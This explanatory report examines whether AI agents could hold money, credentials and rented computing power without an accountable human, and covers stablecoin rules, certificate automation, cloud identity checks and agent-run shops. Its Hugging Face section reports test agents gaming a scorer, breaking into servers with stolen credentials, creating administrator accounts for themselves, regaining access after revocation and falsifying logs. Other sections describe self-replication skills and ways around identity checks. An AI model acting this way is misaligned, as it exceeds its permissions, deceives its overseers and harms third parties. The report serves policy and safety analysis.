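
A freeze only works if it targets the right address before the tokens move, and an agent can create new addresses for free. Someone also has to connect the address to a crime or a sanctioned person. It isn't illegal for software to hold tokens, so an agent that earns money honestly and quietly gives the authorities no obvious grounds for ordering a freeze. Freezing is therefore a good remedy for known theft, but it does little to help find wallets that no human controls.

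### The proposed identity rule for issuers

In June 2026 FinCEN and four federal regulators of banks and credit unions proposed that stablecoin issuers identify their customers much as banks do. An issuer would have to collect a customer's details before opening an account. A company opening an account would need a physical location other than a post office box or virtual office. This could be an obstacle for a company run entirely by software, which may have no premises.

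When someone opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the proposal treats that individual as the customer. It does not mention AI agents, but by the same logic, a human who opened an account for an agent would be the customer.

However, the duty applies only to people who deal directly with the issuer, for example by buying tokens from it or redeeming them for dollars. Receiving tokens from another holder or paying a shop from a private wallet does not make someone the issuer's customer. If a recipient later asks the issuer to redeem the tokens, the redemption could create an account and trigger the identity check.

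*Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered requiring issuers to identify the people involved in every transfer, but provisionally rejected the idea. FinCEN argues that issuers don't receive the information needed to identify people who only use the token's smart contract, and that requiring them to identify everyone would be "nearly impossible" and might cripple the industry. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, remains concerned that the framework does too little about crime in transfers between holders, according to Traders Union's *U.S. regulators propose stablecoin customer-ID rule under GENIUS Act*.

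Most issuers today deal mainly with exchanges and other large firms, so the proposed check would rarely cover the person or program that ends up with the tokens. But checking every holder would stop millions of people, as well as agents, from using stablecoins somewhat like cash, and some of them would switch to tokens without an issuer.

The rule is still a proposal, and comments closed on 21 August. The law firm Troutman expects a final version in 2027, with compliance due 12 months later, and reports an official estimate that the rule would cover about 50 issuers at first. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its rules on issuers' reserves and redemptions. These take effect with the GENIUS Act on 18 January 2027, but *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that they leave money laundering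 and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. Until the identity rule is in place, FinCEN treats issuers as money transmitters, which must verify identities for certain activities but don't have to run a bank-style identification programme.

Exchanges are the more important checkpoint for most holders, who use them to turn tokens into bank money. American exchanges generally count as money services businesses and need procedures to verify their customers. On 17 August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges as well, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026).

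### Spending $10,000

Suppose an agent with its own wallet earns $10,000 in USDC by selling translations. Hodge estimates that all the agents he could identify together move about that much through x402 in a good month. The agent's clients bought the tokens on an exchange, which checked their identities. Neither current law nor the proposed rule requires the issuer to find out who received the tokens.

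The agent now owes $4,000 to a cloud provider, $3,500 to a contractor and $2,500 to a landlord.

| Payment | If the recipient accepts USDC | If the recipient wants a card payment or bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, $4,000 | The payment needs no identified person, though the provider may check its customers | A cardholder or account holder |
| Contractor, $3,500 | The payment needs no identified payer | An account holder |
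| Landlord, $2,500 | The payment needs no identified person, but the lease needs a legal person as tenant | An account holder, as well as a tenant |

Qu and colleagues list cloud services that take cryptocurrency, so the $4,000 may never pass through a bank. The contractor might also accept tokens. To convert them to dollars, she will probably go to an exchange and show her own identity documents, but the exchange will not learn whether a human hired her.

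The landlord is the hardest of the three to pay anonymously. Even if the landlord accepts USDC, an agent cannot sign a lease in its own name. An LLC could sign, perhaps even one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs, but the landlord can ask who is behind the company and insist on a human guarantor.

If the contractor takes tokens but the cloud provider and the landlord require dollars, $6,500 has to pass through someone who can prove their identity. One person with an exchange account and a bank account could make both payments by selling the tokens and sending on the dollars. The exchange and the bank would have that person's real name on file, but they would not necessarily know that the instructions came from an agent.

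## Certificates, keys and tokens issued to software

Unlike wallet keys, most credentials have an issuer that decides who gets them and can withdraw them later. An agent that sells translations needs a certificate for its website, a password for its email and an access token, which works much like a password, for each service its software uses. Some issuers identify a human first, while others check nothing about people.

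### What a website certificate proves

When someone visits an online shop, the shop's server sends the browser a certificate, a small file containing the website's domain name, a public key, an expiry date and the issuer's signature. The browser checks that the signature comes from an issuer on its built-in list and that the server holds the matching private key. If both checks succeed, the visitor has an encrypted connection to a server whose operator controlled the domain name when the issuer last tested it. The visitor still doesn't know who that operator is or whether they will deliver the goods.

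Most issuers can test control of a domain without any human involvement. The usual method is an open standard called ACME, which the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt made popular:

1. A program on the shop's server creates a pair of keys and asks for a certificate.
2. The issuer replies with a random value and tells the program to publish it under the shop's domain name.
3. The program publishes the value.
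4. The issuer looks it up from several places on the internet.
5. If the value is there, the issuer sends the certificate, and the program installs it.

The process can take less than a minute, and the program repeats it before each certificate expires. The issuer learns that the program can change what appears under the domain name, but not who, if anyone, the program works for.

"Extended validation" certificates still require more thorough identity checks, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. But the main browsers stopped showing the verified organisation's name beside the address in 2019, so a website loses little by not having this type of certificate.

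A human is more likely to be involved a step earlier, when someone rents the domain name from a registrar. Registrars collect contact details and payment but seldom ask for a passport. They can also suspend the name, which stops visitors from reaching the website even if its certificate is still valid.

### Certificates that expire sooner

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for these certificates. In April 2025 it voted to cut their maximum life in stages from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* gives the dates of the reductions, and Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first took effect on schedule.

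The last two columns below are calculated for an organisation with 1,000 websites and one certificate for each. The calculations assume that every certificate runs for its full life, that a thief steals a key at a random moment, and that nobody revokes the certificate.

| Date of issue | Maximum life | Certificates needed a year | Average time a stolen key stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 917 | 199 days |
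| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1,825 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7,766 | 24 days |

Even without a theft, a domain's former owner who kept the private key could impersonate the website until the old certificate expired. Issuers also make mistakes. The Forum therefore decided that issuers must test control of the domain more often as well. By 2029 they will be able to rely on an earlier test for only 10 days, down from 398, so they will have to repeat the test for nearly every certificate.

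The shorter limit on certificate lifetimes makes human approval impractical for anyone with many websites. If an employee spent ten minutes approving each certificate, the organisation in the table would need about 150 hours a year under the old limit and almost 1,300 under the new one. Davidson (2025) calls automation "essential" in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*. His employer, DigiCert, issues certificates and benefits from that conclusion, but he is right about owners of many sites. The owner of a single site could still renew by hand eight times a year.

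An employee renewing a certificate by hand might notice that nobody knows what the website is for. With automatic renewal, no one has to ask, as long as someone pays for the domain name and the server. Shorter certificate lifetimes protect well against a thief with a stolen key, but not against an agent that controls the domain, because it can legitimately pass the test of domain control at every renewal.

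### Credentials that name someone

A software publisher uses a code-signing certificate to sign its programs, and Windows warns users about programs from unknown publishers. The certificate's issuer must verify the publisher's legal identity, for example from a company register or an individual's identity document. Since June 2023 the publisher has also had to keep the private key in secure hardware. The check on a company is limited by what the register records, and Ohio's register need not show who owns an LLC. Many publishers let an automated system sign each new version, so a program can be signed in an organisation's name without any human there having looked at it.

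The European Union's qualified electronic signature comes closer to requiring a human for each act. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature, and only a human can hold one (a company can have an electronic "seal" instead). The provider must verify the holder's identity in person or by an equally reliable method, and the holder must be able to keep the signing key under their sole control. The holder usually signs by entering a PIN or approving the signature on a phone.

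An AI agent can draft a contract and send it to the holder, but cannot be the signatory. If the holder gives the agent the PIN, the holder becomes a nominee, and the other party to the contract sees the same valid signature as if the holder had signed personally. Unlike Meow's customers, who take a selfie once, the holder has to give away a PIN that the law says they should keep to themselves, and will find it hard to deny responsibility afterwards.

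### Identities for AI agents

Most current work on agent identity tries to show which program is acting and what it may do. Blycha and colleagues describe several systems for this. OAuth lets a user authorise a program to use another service without giving the program their password. SPIFFE gives each running program its own credential. Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds agents to the directory where a company manages staff accounts, and the company can record a human sponsor for each agent.

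In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on how companies should identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions, including how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. These are the right questions for tying an agent to an accountable person, but a concept paper does not require anyone to do so. The paper also concentrates on agents that a company runs on its own systems, whereas a bank or a landlord mostly has to deal with other people's agents.

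Blycha and colleagues go further, proposing an independent registry that would tie every AI system to at least one identified legal person, and software that would check the system's legal authority each time it acted. But a company is a legal person, so unless the registry also required a human, an agent could be accurately registered to one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs. One limit the paper lists is that some participants would be outside the framework, and these are likely to include the agents that people worry about most.

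None of these systems helps when an agent simply logs in with its user's password, as some bank customers' agents do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board.

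About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test were on the board, and 700 of those joined the attack. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

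According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The credentials allowed whoever held them to make changes on the platform. The agent posted them on the message board. By 13 July the agents had combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers, took credentials belonging to the company itself, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control of a connected group of servers.

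Any questions Hugging Face asked those users at sign-up had no bearing on the agents. The company's own credentials are even stronger evidence that authority granted to others can make issuance checks irrelevant, because no outsider could have obtained them by applying. But the agents also relied on software flaws, without which they would probably have been limited to whatever the 14 credentials allowed.

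The agents also misused authority that OpenAI had deliberately given them. Many of them shared one credential for an internal service that supplies software packages, and in May, agents in training used it to leave each other notes. A shared credential makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and cancelling it cuts off every agent that uses it.

OpenAI writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, although the agents were pursuing a test score and kept their access for days at most.

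### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents running on a model the company could not identify. The company reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

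The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its systems. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and reported them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

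Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier chances to stop the breach. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and to an earlier message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and fixed some of the weaknesses. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

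On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible and locked away its weights, the files that make up the model. It also promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring. In November California sued the company, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing such models without adequate safeguards.

METR's account of the agents' behaviour is independent, but its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read most of the records. They did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so OpenAI is the main source for both. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale, which is a reason for caution about the self-written logs in Delaware's draft.

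### The AI tool at Binance

People can also take over authority a company has given its software. In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies responsibility.

In *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Greig (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance found the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned much about the engineer and other developers. They later used fake job interviews and compromised more employees' devices. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the hackers then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that control its wallets. The withdrawals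 continued for nearly four hours.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the new element in the theft was Binance's AI, rather than any AI the attackers had. Checking the tool's identity would not have helped, because it really was Binance's tool. It is more useful to ask why the tool could reach the wallet systems. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that, according to one of Binance's chief executives, the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them again.

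This theft shows how much a company can lose through a tool it has trusted with access. Humans carried it out, so it is not evidence that AI agents seek power. But an agent that already had such access could misuse it to get money without first setting up a fake job interview.

### Who can withdraw a credential

| Credential | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | Who has a list |
|---|---|---|---|
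| Website certificate | The issuer | Within 24 hours in serious cases, though browsers may not notice | Anyone, by searching public logs for the domain name |
| Code-signing certificate | The issuer | Usually within days, though programs signed earlier may still run | The issuer |
| Qualified signature | The provider | Within 24 hours of accepting a request | The provider |
| Password or token | The service, and usually the user | Often at once, after someone notices the problem | Each service, for its own accounts |
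| Entry in a company's agent directory | The company | Often within minutes | The company, for agents it has registered |
| Wallet key | Nobody | Never | Nobody |

The CA/Browser Forum admits that issuers do not consistently revoke certificates on time, and that browsers cannot always get reliable information about which certificates are still valid. It considers expiry dates far more dependable, which is one reason it shortened certificate lifetimes. Tokens are easier to revoke because the service that issued a token can reject it at the next use, but someone has to know that the token has leaked. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset and still worked when OpenAI's agent tried them.

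Cancelling a credential also achieves little if the agent can make another. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left behind. They used it to create new administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, so cancelling those credentials one at a time would not have kept the agents out. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created for themselves.

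No institution keeps a full list of what one agent holds. The public logs show every certificate for a given domain name, but anyone searching them has to know which domain names the agent controls. A company's directory lists only the agents the company knows about, and Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have staff using agents without approval. Even OpenAI had trouble finding everything, though it ran the agents itself and had help from outside experts. It reported that it had shut down everything based on that family of models by 23 July, then found one more version on 29 July.

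Without a list, it is safest to replace everything an intruder might have touched. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about, began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to renew their tokens. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected to the affected engineers. A company can do this only for the credentials it issued itself, and doing so inconveniences its honest users. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners OpenAI had to notify separately.

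An agent with accounts at twenty services could keep most of them after one service discovered it. If someone switched off the computers it ran on, it would lose access to all twenty, at least for a while. OpenAI was able to switch off its agents this way because it controlled the computers they ran on.

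## Renting computing power and identity checks on cloud customers

To survive a shutdown like OpenAI's, an agent would need a copy of its model on machines that someone else controls, which it would ordinarily rent from a cloud provider. Computing power is a more immediate need than a bank account, which an agent can go a month without, because the agent stops as soon as its computers do.

### What a model costs to run

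The chips running a model have to hold all its weights, the numbers that make up the model, in memory. If an agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with a trillion weights compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip that many providers rent out, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven H100s could just hold the weights, and they usually come in servers of eight. A model with 30 billion weights of one byte each would fit on one H100.

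An H100 has mostly rented for $2 to $4 an hour in recent years, although prices change with demand and the largest clouds have often charged more. The table uses an assumed price of $3 an hour and a 730-hour month.

| H100s rented | What they are enough for | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small open-weight model | $2,190 |
| 8 | A large open-weight model | $17,520 |
| About 760 | The threshold in a US export rule of November 2026 | $1.7 million |
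| 10,000 | Training a substantial new model | $21.9 million |

The eight-chip server costs more than all the agents Hodge could identify were spending through x402 in a month, but a small business could afford it. It can run many copies of an agent at once because the chips process many requests together. So an agent would be a small customer if it rented only enough computing power to keep running, but a very large one if it rented enough to train its own successor.

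### Opening an account

A new customer typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The provider's software checks that the card works and looks for signs of fraud. New accounts have usage limits, and at the large clouds the limit for AI chips often starts at or near zero. To raise it, the customer fills in a form explaining what the chips are for, and either software or an employee reviews the request. Anyone who wants hundreds of chips usually has to negotiate a contract with sales staff, who may ask for a credit check, a deposit and a commitment of several months.

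These checks mostly protect the provider from unpaid bills. Thieves have long used stolen cards to rent computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. A customer who pays in advance removes most of that risk, and some smaller providers accept stablecoins. Larger orders get more scrutiny, but much of it concerns the customer's credit. For orders the size of those in the first two rows of the table, the customer may never speak to a human.

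A cloud provider has unusually strong power over an AI agent running on its servers because it can shut the agent down within minutes, which a bank can't do by closing the agent's account. But the provider needs a reason to act. It can see how many chips a customer uses and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally inspect what the customer's software does, and business customers would object if it did. An agent that sells translations and pays its bills therefore looks like any other translation business.

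### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed mandatory identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was meant to carry out an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American computers to attack American targets.

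The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means computers, storage and networks on which customers run software of their own choice. The law firm Blank Rome divides it into three parts:

- American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify who their foreign customers were.
- The Commerce Department could restrict or forbid access by particular foreign persons, or by customers in particular countries.
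- Providers and resellers would have to report foreign persons who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

A provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which they used the account. It would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners. It could choose its own verification methods, much as a bank can, provided it wrote them down and followed them.

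A provider's duty to report model training depended on what it knew. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that such training was highly probable, and the government could infer that awareness if the provider had deliberately avoided finding out.

The rule would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, although they would have had to ask every customer enough to tell who was foreign. A company formed in Ohio is American, so one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs could probably have rented computers without additional verification. The drafters were thinking of Chinese and Russian hackers. A rule aimed at software with no human behind it would also have to cover domestic customers.

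### Why providers objected

Many of the companies covered by the proposed rule don't rent out anything that could run an AI model. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* calls the definition of covered services "expansive" and says it included proxy services, networks that deliver web content, and services that look up domain names. Fenwick also lists requirements for internal and outside audits and for government approval of each provider's identification programme. i2Coalition, a trade group, complained in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the definition was vague, and wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about the models they were training.

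That last request would have weakened the reporting duty, since a customer with something to hide could sign the certificate anyway. But the providers had a good reason for it, because a cloud company that does not inspect its customers' work has few other ways of knowing what they are training. Banks face a similar problem when they rely on a company's own statement of who controls it.

Others doubted that the scheme was worthwhile. The United States first declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015. Nearly a decade later, the technology policy think tank ITIF complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that there was still little public information about the threat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, calling identity checks costly, hard on small businesses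 and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale.

The Chamber represents companies that would have paid for the checks, but its doubts that they would stop hackers are reasonable, since a professional criminal can use a stolen identity or somebody else's hacked server. The checks might be more effective against an AI agent with no human help. If a provider required a live selfie and a driving licence, as Meow does, the agent would have to find a person to supply them or fake them.

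### What became of it

Comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in an online regulation tracker, records no later step. Another tracker, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025. By then the part about training models had lost much of its basis, because Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

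The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda does not list the proposal among the rules planned, completed or withdrawn. The proposal therefore looks dormant, though the evidence is weak because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. No federal rule in force appears to require American cloud providers in general to verify who their customers are. Sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and countries, so they have some reason to check identities, but they can decide how.

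A more recent bill would require less of cloud providers. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June, which would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

### The rule on remote access to chips

American law has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000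 H100 chips, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Bureau clear authority over remote access but leave the details to later regulations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had still not voted on its version in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS considers the Senate text too narrow because it covers only rented infrastructure. A company that trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, could fall outside the law.

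The Bureau then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. Online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

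"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the count covers "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by splitting its chips between two buildings. The firm also considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

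The rule requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. This is the closest American law now comes to the 2024 proposal. At the scale where it applies, the rule could also be an obstacle for an ownerless company. An operator tracing the ownership of Bayern's two LLCs would be led from each company back to the other, and could not easily rule out Chinese control.

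The rule otherwise does little to restrict an AI agent. It applies based on where a company is located and how much computing power it rents, regardless of whether a human or software places the order. Eight chips are about a hundredth of the threshold, and the rule doesn't cover an agent working for a company in Texas, however much computing power it rents.

### Testing the skills an agent would need

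AISI has tested whether models could get through this process themselves. It used RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. By summer 2025, models had a success rate of over 60% on 11 of the evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and staying there.

In AISI's tests, the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy a model onto new computers and keep access afterwards. This may be because the early steps mostly involve using websites and filling in forms, while keeping access means handling failures for weeks without human help.

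The models were strongest at the steps that banks and cloud providers guard, which is a concern for anyone relying on account checks. But a real provider's fraud software changes without notice, and one suspicious answer can end the attempt. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

As a rough illustration, a real attempt that took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A lower chance of success at the later steps would reduce that figure, and being able to retry would raise it.

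AISI's results cover models released up to October 2025. METR assessed agents inside AI companies in early 2026 and found that they were also weak at persisting, but expected this weakness to shrink within months. In July, OpenAI's agents quickly got back online after the company revoked their credentials, which suggests that it has shrunk. But OpenAI could still turn the agents off, so the incident shows that they could regain access, not that they could survive on rented machines.

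### How far concentrated supply helps

People who see computing power as a strong chokepoint usually start with how few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can count and stop. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world's cloud services, so a customer refused by all three could lose access to much of the market.

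Few firms can supply a cluster of 10,000 chips, renting one costs more than $20 million a month, and the seller will want to know who is paying. An AI agent would therefore find it very hard to train a frontier model on rented computers without several people noticing.

Control is much weaker over a rental of eight chips. Nvidia may decide who buys a chip, but the buyer can rent it to someone else, who can rent it out again. Many small providers and resellers now do this, and they are like the ten banks that decide independently. A common identity rule would make them more like the banks that share one check, and small rentals are not a chokepoint mainly because no such rule exists. In the Chinese rentals, strict control over chip sales did not stop companies from lawfully using the chips remotely.

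An agent that runs on a closed model depends on the developer's servers unless it steals the weights, so the developer can stop it no matter how many chips it rents. According to IAPS, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic then shut off access to the models. Nobody can shut off access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap also applies to RepliBench, open models would have passed 60% by about spring 2026.

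An agent may not need to rent computing power, because its sponsor has already rented it. The agents in *RSIGym*, at Alibaba and at OpenAI all started on computers that someone else was paying for, and identity checks would have found a real company with a real bank account. Only the sponsor is then well placed to notice extra use, and the bill may not reveal it, as in *RSIGym*, where the balance did not change.

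## Shops run by AI agents and the people who work for them

An AI agent with money and computers still needs people for physical work such as stacking shelves or making coffee. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has let agents run several small shops, the later ones with human staff. The shops show how much of a business a company can leave to software while signing the contracts itself. They do not test whether software can get past a landlord or a labour inspector alone, because a company openly sponsored every shop.

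### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers (Anthropic's staff) over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs to request restocking. Under its instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces these instructions but leaves the starting sum blank.

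Claudius was led to believe it was emailing a wholesaler, but its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler. The trial therefore tested an agent's judgement about what to buy, but not whether an outside supplier would accept an order from software.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which together cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have attended a contract signing in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer to deliver orders.

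Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records of customers and orders, use a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

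Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message announcing a $15,000 revenue target, it miscalculated the amount still needed by $64.

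Both agents also nearly broke the law without realizing it. They were about to agree on a fixed price for a January delivery of onions when an employee pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as its security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Humans stepped in both times, so the agents did not achieve the better results of phase two entirely on their own. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

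### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. They gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, more than Luna's budget, so the landlord must have been relying on Andon Labs to pay it.

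Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed Andon Market's brand, picked the books and candles, and set the opening hours. It also arranged to sell local artists' work on consignment, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." It more or less operates the shop, but it doesn't own the shop or anything else.

Luna, the AI store manager, also chose the staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when applicants asked. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna selected, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

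In August, news spread that Luna had fired one of its workers. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* said that the agent "decided to fire one", but The Next Web described a smaller role for Luna. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to find the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The hiring is stronger evidence of an agent deciding who gets a job.

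The business has gone badly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday in September, with $60,000 of the $100,000 left.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also signed a lease for a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge of it. Mona ran on Google's Gemini but had switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June. According to *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, the agent arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks.

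Mona's mistakes were more newsworthy than its sales. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but staff told it that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they named the "Hall of Shame".

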